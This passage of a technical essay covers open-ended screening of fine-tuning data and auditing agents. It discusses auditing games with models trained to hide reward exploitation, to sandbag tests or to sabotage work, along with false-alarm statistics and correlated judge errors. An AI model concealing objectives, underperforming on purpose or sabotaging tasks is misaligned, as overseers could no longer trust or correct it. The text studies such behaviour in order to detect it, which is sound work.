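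The protein data is the most interesting case for an open-ended screen because training on it made the model less cautious, a side effect that a developer might well leave off a list of traits. Before training, the model analysed a sequence at length and explained how uncertain its conclusions were. Afterwards it named a disease in a few words, apparently inventing the answer for sequences it had not seen. An experiment that counts it as a mistake when the agent flags this change cannot measure the false positive rate of an open-ended screen.

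Egler and colleagues point out that a strong auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless model if it tries hard enough. Their agent could compare the fine-tuned model with the starting model, but it had no benign fine-tuning run to use as a control.

### Open questions, fixed scoring

Egler and colleagues kept the agent's instructions general to avoid pointing it to particular attacks. The agent decides what to ask and can pursue a suspicion that nobody had in advance, which makes it more open-ended than any list of traits.

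The scoring is much narrower. The agent is instructed to consider whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers would be useful in practice, whether it responds harmfully to innocent requests, and how far any misalignment spreads. The highest scores are for "severe and systematic safety failures". The benchmark is narrow too, because it contains only harmful requests.

Suppose a dataset gives a model the outlook of someone in the 19th century, or a habit of discouraging users from asking anyone else for advice. The model might still refuse every harmful request. The agent could notice the change, report it and still give the model a score of 1, which would be correct under the agent's instructions.

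A developer could change the instructions to have the agent report every difference in disposition from the starting model and separately rate how much each one matters. This would take almost no work to try, but the agent would report many more changes, and the detection and false positive rates above would no longer apply.

### Searching for an unknown flaw

Auditing games test this more open kind of search. One group trains a model to have a flaw, and other people or agents try to find it without being told what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

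People cannot replay the game once they know the answer, which makes it hard to compare methods. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, therefore repeats the game with agents in place of the teams. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, as did the agents that Egler and colleagues later built. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data was key to winning, as were tools for reading the model's internals.

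*AuditBench* extends the idea to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours among them. Some of these behaviours are close to dispositions nobody would think to list. One model becomes much more peppy as a conversation goes on, and another gets defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, doesn't see the training data. It ends each attempt with ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right.

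With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but for one model, which had a bias against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from one to eight in 16 attempts.

The agent often had the evidence but failed to use it. With the peppy model, another auditing tool supplied summaries that directly described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook that enthusiasm for sycophancy. In an open-ended screen, an agent may notice an unfamiliar disposition but report it under the name of a familiar one. A developer who reads only the conclusion will then learn about the wrong problem.

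The results also depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger form of training against confessing. Most fine-tuning data looks more like the conversations than the documents. Unlike these agents, a developer who screens data would at least be able to read it.

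Sheshadri and colleagues could not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model, because every model in the benchmark has a flaw and the agent gets ten guesses.

### Games with harmless models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models as decoys. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one could. A team of three or four people had 160 working hours to identify which of five models were sandbagging, without training them. Two were sandbagging and three were decoys. The team caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three decoys.

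The decoys had habits that made them look suspicious, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. Their makers chose these habits to cause confusion, so the test was harsher than a typical customer's dataset. But ordinary fine-tuning also leaves odd habits, and an auditor looking for anything unusual will find them. The result shows that false positives are a risk, but five models and one team are too few to estimate their rate.

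*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better outcome on an easier task. Three of the five models tested sabotaged work for Anthropic without trying to conceal it, and the other two were harmless. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the models. He judged all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

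The agent alone would have exposed only one of the three. It had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but this evidence disappeared from the overall report and the average scores. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. Pooling results can therefore hide a rare change as well as cancel out errors. A developer who combines several audits should read the worst transcripts from each, not only the summaries.

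The harmless models made the agent's task harder because they had also been fine-tuned and behaved more erratically than the public version of Claude. Treutlein and colleagues note that all three saboteurs would have stood out immediately among models as well behaved as the public version. But the harmless models would also have looked suspicious if the public version had been the only comparison.

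A stronger auditor can still flag benign models. In *RSI Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol examined models that other agents had trained, some of which also had a hidden property planted in them. It was told the starting model and the main task, but it could examine only the finished model. It flagged 68% of the tampered models and 36% of the benign ones. Most of the false flags came from mistaking the effects of narrow training for a planted property. A developer screening a dataset can also give the agent the training data and a benign control run for the same task, which this auditor lacked.

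## Keeping false alarms tolerable

An auditor that flags 36% of harmless models, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, would be of little use to a company that handles thousands of fine-tuning jobs. Open-ended screens are more prone to false alarms than fixed-trait screens because they test many more hypotheses, so more come out positive by chance. They also pick up every change that fine-tuning causes, most of which are harmless.

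Spurious differences and harmless changes both cause false alarms, but they need different remedies. A difference is spurious when the two models behave alike and their sampled answers differ only by chance. A harmless change is real but does not matter, such as a habit of rhyming after training on recipes in rhyme. Collecting more answers removes spurious differences, but it only makes the developer more certain that a harmless change is real, and someone still has to decide that it is harmless.

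### Testing many hypotheses

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two models that behave alike. If the developer runs 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Without a correction for multiple testing, testing the 135 hypotheses that Pope and colleagues applied to one set of prompts would produce about seven false findings on average. Testing each of the 2.1 million features in the autoencoder that Wang and colleagues used would produce about 105,000.

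These counts leave out the hypotheses that nobody wrote down. A language model given 1,000 pairs of answers could find countless patterns, and it reports the most striking ones, some of which will be coincidences. If the developer then tests a hypothesis on the answers that suggested it, a coincidence will look like a real pattern. The remedy is to test the hypothesis on new prompts, which is called held-out confirmation. Kempf and colleagues did this with 500 new prompts, and treated agreement with the original 1,000 only as a check on consistency. The developer has to fix the wording of each hypothesis beforehand, because rewording it to fit the new answers would again mean testing it on the answers that shaped it.

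After that, the developer only has to correct for the hypotheses on the list. Suppose a screen of a pilot run on financial data produces ten hypotheses. For each one, a judge picks the answer in each new pair that fits the hypothesis better. If the models don't differ, each pick is a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of getting at least as many picks for the predicted model by luck, so 8 out of 8 has a p-value of 0.5⁸, or about 0.004.

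| The fine-tuned model ... | Picks for the predicted model | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives harmful financial advice | 17 of 17 | 0.000008 | 0.005 |
| discourages users from asking anyone else | 8 of 8 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| uses more exclamation marks | 13 of 16 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| leaves out greetings | 12 of 15 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| mentions sport more often | 11 of 14 | 0.029 | 0.025 |
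| prefers British spelling | 9 of 11 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| makes more jokes | 14 of 20 | 0.058 | 0.035 |

The other three hypotheses have p-values above 0.3. Without a correction, six of the ten pass at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the limit becomes 0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005 and only the top two pass. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

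The Benjamini-Hochberg correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the i-th a limit of i × 0.05 ÷ 10. The developer finds the last hypothesis whose p-value is within its limit and accepts it along with every hypothesis before it. Here the last is the hypothesis about greetings, so four pass. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the accepted findings will be false on average.

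Bonferroni suits a screen that rejects a dataset because of one finding. Benjamini-Hochberg is better when a person reads the findings, because one wrong item in a list of 20 does little harm, while Bonferroni can discard a rare but serious change. With ten hypotheses, a behaviour that shows up in only seven pairs cannot pass Bonferroni even if all seven picks are right (p = 0.008). Kempf and colleagues' result for harmful advice, the 17 out of 17 in the top row, would pass Bonferroni in a list of 6,500 hypotheses.

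Neither correction helps when the tool itself creates the difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that crosscoders can report a feature as new when fine-tuning has only changed the direction that represents it. It recommends treating such features as hypotheses that need further validation.

Steering is one way to validate the features a method picks out, because it tests whether they cause the trained behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) ran this test for several methods on ten model organisms. Its own method found a causal feature in all ten, while the alternatives did so in only four to six. In most cases only the top-ranked feature had any effect. Although the paper calls the failures false positives, these rates don't show how often the methods would raise an alarm about a harmless fine-tune, because all ten models had a trained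 behaviour to find.

### How many control runs a developer needs

A difference that holds up on new prompts is a real difference between two particular models. It may still be an accident of one training run, or something that any fine-tuning on similar data would cause. Benign control runs address both possibilities. The developer gives the candidate and k control runs the same score, and computes

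p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (k + 1)

If the candidate is harmless and comparable to the k controls, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all k + 1 runs. Its chance of ranking first is therefore 1 ÷ (k + 1), and the p-value can't be smaller than that. With five controls, the smallest possible p-value is 17%, however extreme the candidate is. Reaching the 5% level requires at least 19 controls, and reaching the 1% level requires at least 99.

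The earlier rule of two standard deviations above the mean seems to avoid this only because it assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. Even if they do, five runs give only a rough estimate of the mean and standard deviation, so the rule would flag about 7% of harmless runs, compared with 2.3% if both were known exactly.

Ninety-nine runs are practical when they are short. At the earlier estimate of 500 seconds for a pilot run on a fifth of the panda data, they would take about 14 hours of GPU time. The developer can reuse the runs for every candidate with the same starting model, training method and length of run.

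Testing 40 hypotheses separately against the controls would take at least 799 control runs, because the Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value limit for each one to 0.00125. Far fewer are enough if every control goes through the whole screen, including the language model that writes the hypotheses and the judge that rates them, and only the final scores are compared. If the candidate gets a 7 out of 10 for severity, and two of 99 controls get 7 or more, the p-value is (2 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1), or 0.03. This one comparison accounts for all the hypotheses the screen might have produced, and for harmless changes that are common among the controls.

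The p-value is only valid if the controls resemble the candidate in everything except the harm. CANARY's tests compared harmful data with only two harmless alternatives. The largest set of matched controls comes from Domingues and colleagues, who trained 104 control models, nearly all on a harmful dataset's prompts paired with good answers. On their scale, where 1 is the worst possible behaviour, the controls moved by an average of −0.023, with a standard deviation of 0.063, while the harmful fine-tunes moved by 0.233.

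A threshold two standard deviations above the controls' mean would be 0.103. That separates the averages well, but it would miss one of the eight models, Gemma-4-31B, which harmful data moved by an average of only 0.079. The average was low because most of the model's scores barely changed, even though its score for deception rose by 0.425. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once per dataset, so their figures can't be used to estimate how much the score would vary between runs on the same data.

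Controls can also hide a real problem. Wang and colleagues had an internal test version of GPT-4o that sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and fine-tuning it on harmless data written by people made this worse. The problem was in the model rather than the data, so a control run would probably have shown the same change as the candidate, and comparing the two would have hidden it. The developer should therefore also compare the controls with the starting model.

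### What harmless data does to a model

Matched good answers are an easy case. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried harmless but odd data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes in art, music and the like, and separately on 200 ordinary questions with correct answers that mentioned excrement. They then asked each model Betley and colleagues' eight general questions, 150 times each.

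The judge rated 5.88% of the coherent answers as misaligned after fine-tuning on the data about tastes and 4.52% after fine-tuning on the data about excrement. Gupta and colleagues cite a rate of 4.01% from an earlier experiment with deliberately misaligned code. A threshold low enough to catch that code would have flagged both harmless datasets.

Some of these answers may reflect a real loss of safety. Gupta and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish weaker safeguards from lost ability or a new persona. A judge can also mistake an odd style for malice, for example when a model trained on fiction answers a serious question as if telling a story.

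The rate also depends on the judge. When Gupta and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini and rescored the same answers about tastes, the misaligned share rose from 3.72% to 8.02%. With the original judge, counting scores of exactly 30 as misaligned raised it from 3.72% to 9.62%. Averaging over the judge's possible scores, as described at the start, gave 5.88% whether or not 30 counted as misaligned. A developer should therefore compare a candidate's rate only with controls scored using the same judge, instructions and threshold, not with a published rate.

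Short pilot runs can also raise false alarms. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless data written by people. A pilot run that short could flag almost any such dataset, unless the control runs were equally short and also used text written by people.

Kempf and colleagues found side effects of another kind in the Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. One of their hypotheses was that the model made up facts more often. That hypothesis applied to 26.5% of the new prompts and was right 72% of the time. Nobody had trained the model to do this, but a developer would want to know about it, so the finding, like the auditing agent's criticism of the protein data, is not a false alarm.

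### Judging a change that nobody named

Once the screen has confirmed a change and described it in words, the developer can check it against the stated purpose of the fine-tune or a written standard of conduct, or ask a person to judge it.

Judging a change by purpose means asking whether it helps with the task the customer described. Rhyming is expected in a model for rhyming recipes, and brevity in one for text messages. Discouraging users from seeking other advice serves neither purpose. In their audit instructions, Egler and colleagues identified the models and the data file but did not mention what the customer wanted. If they had stated that the insecure code was for a security course, that might have explained the security holes the agent found, but not why they appeared in code for ordinary requests.

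Asking whether the customer or the users would object to a change if they knew about it is more useful than asking only whether the change serves a purpose. Many harmless changes serve no purpose, such as more frequent exclamation marks, and a customer can state a harmful or false purpose.

A written standard sets out how the model should behave whatever its task. Egler and colleagues used a short one, based on the safety policies of leading AI companies. A broader standard could also require the model to be honest and to let users make their own decisions. Discouraging users from seeking other advice would then break a rule, even though nobody had that habit in mind when writing the standard.

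Standards can be too strict or too loose. If we literally required the model to refuse every harmful request, we would have to flag ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, because it slightly weakened the model's refusals. But a model with a 19th-century persona might not break any rule until a user asks for medical advice.

Under any standard, a judge needs to see example answers and the prompts that led to them, as well as a description of the change. Gupta and colleagues tested two classifiers, which other researchers had trained to detect deception from a model's activations, on answers that were false but not deceptive. These included sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and an actor reciting a lie from a script. The classifiers flagged between 87% and 100% of these answers as deceptive. A judge who reads only "the model makes more false statements" could make the same mistake.

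A person can consider this context, ask the customer a question and admit to being unsure. But people are slow and can miss the importance of something unfamiliar. Someone reading about a sarcasm feature before anyone had linked sarcasm to emergent misalignment might well have dismissed it.

### Whether the list comes back

One objection is that this only moves the list of traits to a later step. A standard of conduct is a list of values, and an LLM judge has learned what counts as harmful from examples of known harms. If a disposition is so new that nobody thought to look for it, the judge may not classify it as harmful either. The screen would then detect the change, describe it correctly and still pass it.

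However, a list does less damage at the judging step than at the screening step. A fixed-trait screen never shows the developer an unlisted trait, but a judge has a description and examples of the change and can apply a general question, such as whether users would be worse off. People routinely make this kind of judgement, as when a manager applies a rule against misleading customers without a list of every misleading sentence. General values also change more slowly than lists of behaviours, because they usually cover new ways of harming people.

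The second answer is stronger, but only if the screen reports every confirmed change, not just those the judge flagged. The developer can then keep the ones it didn't flag and judge them again when someone discovers a new kind of harm. The second answer also requires each change to be described accurately. The agent that mistook rising enthusiasm for sycophancy would have sent the wrong change to the judge, and a better standard for judging could not have corrected that.

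### When most jobs are harmless

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because harmless jobs greatly outnumber harmful ones. If h is the share of jobs that are harmful, d the share of those that the screen detects, and f its false positive rate, then

precision = h × d ÷ (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

When given all its tools, the agent built by Egler and colleagues detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false positive rate. The table applies these rates to 10,000 jobs.

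| Share of jobs that are harmful | Harmful jobs caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 562 | 90 | 86% |
| 1% | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 100 | 5% |

In the experiment, where most audits were of harmful fine-tunes, about 90 of the 91 alarms were correct. At a company where one fine-tuning job in 1,000 is harmful, about 19 out of 20 of the same agent's alarms would be false. For half its alarms to be correct there, the agent would need a false positive rate of about 0.056%. Confirming a rate that low would require testing it on over 5,000 harmless datasets without a single false alarm.

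Whether a precision of 36% is tolerable depends on what the company does with flagged jobs. If it rejects them all, it turns away 99 innocent customers to stop 56 harmful jobs. If a person instead reviews each of the 155 flagged jobs for two hours, the reviews take about 310 hours, compared with 20,000 hours for all 10,000 jobs. Either way, the other 44 harmful jobs get through.

These calculations treat the 1% false-alarm rate as exact, but it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits. If the audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If 1% of jobs were harmful, precision would be about 96% at the low end of that interval and about 9% at the high end.

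The uncertainty is greater than this, since the 100 audits cover only five datasets. At the chosen threshold, the agent did not regularly flag any of the five. It could still regularly flag up to 45% of all harmless datasets, because even at that rate, five datasets drawn at random would include none of the ones it regularly flags about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Egler and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same audits, which tends to make the false-alarm rate look lower than it would on new ones. Auditing a hundred different harmless datasets once each would have been much more informative.

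### Adding a second stage

A company can use a cheap screen first and examine only the flagged jobs more closely. Suppose 1% of 10,000 jobs are harmful, and the first screen flags 56 harmful jobs and 99 harmless ones. If the second stage keeps 90% of the flagged harmful jobs and 10% of the flagged harmless ones, about 50 harmful and 10 harmless jobs remain. Precision, the share of flagged jobs that are harmful, rises from 36% to 84%.

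That 10% has to hold for the harmless jobs the first stage has already flagged, which look the most suspicious. A second stage might clear 90% of ordinary harmless jobs but only 20% of these, because the same odd features mislead both stages. About 79 false alarms would then remain, and precision would be 39%, hardly better than before.

LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly for accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Using the two best models as judges may therefore produce judgments that are less independent than those of two weaker models.

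Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, another kind of automatic judge. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. None of these three papers studied screens for fine-tuning data, but such screens use LLM judges at several points.

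The two judges that Domingues and colleagues used, one from Meta and one from OpenAI, may also make the same errors. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.80 with each other but only about 0.6 with human labels. Shared errors would explain this gap, but the gap overstates how many errors the judges share, because the human labels came from one person and covered a smaller sample with many deliberately difficult cases.

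*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges whose errors are correlated. A developer would first need to measure that correlation on cases with known answers, which it doesn't have for an unfamiliar disposition.

Pooling ten audits helped Egler and colleagues, even though the same model carried out all of them, because pooling can cancel random errors. It cannot cancel a mistake that all ten agents make, and a test on five harmless datasets is unlikely to reveal such mistakes.

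A second stage is most useful when it brings new evidence. Testing on new prompts filters out differences that appeared in the first answers by chance. A second pilot run with the examples in a different order filters out changes that arose by chance in training, but it also misses some real effects that don't appear in every run. A control run on the same subject shows which changes come with the subject. A harmless change will still appear with new prompts and in a second pilot run, and it may pass the control too. The developer then needs a judgement of whether it matters, preferably from a person who knows the fine-tune's purpose and reads the answers before seeing the first judge's verdict.
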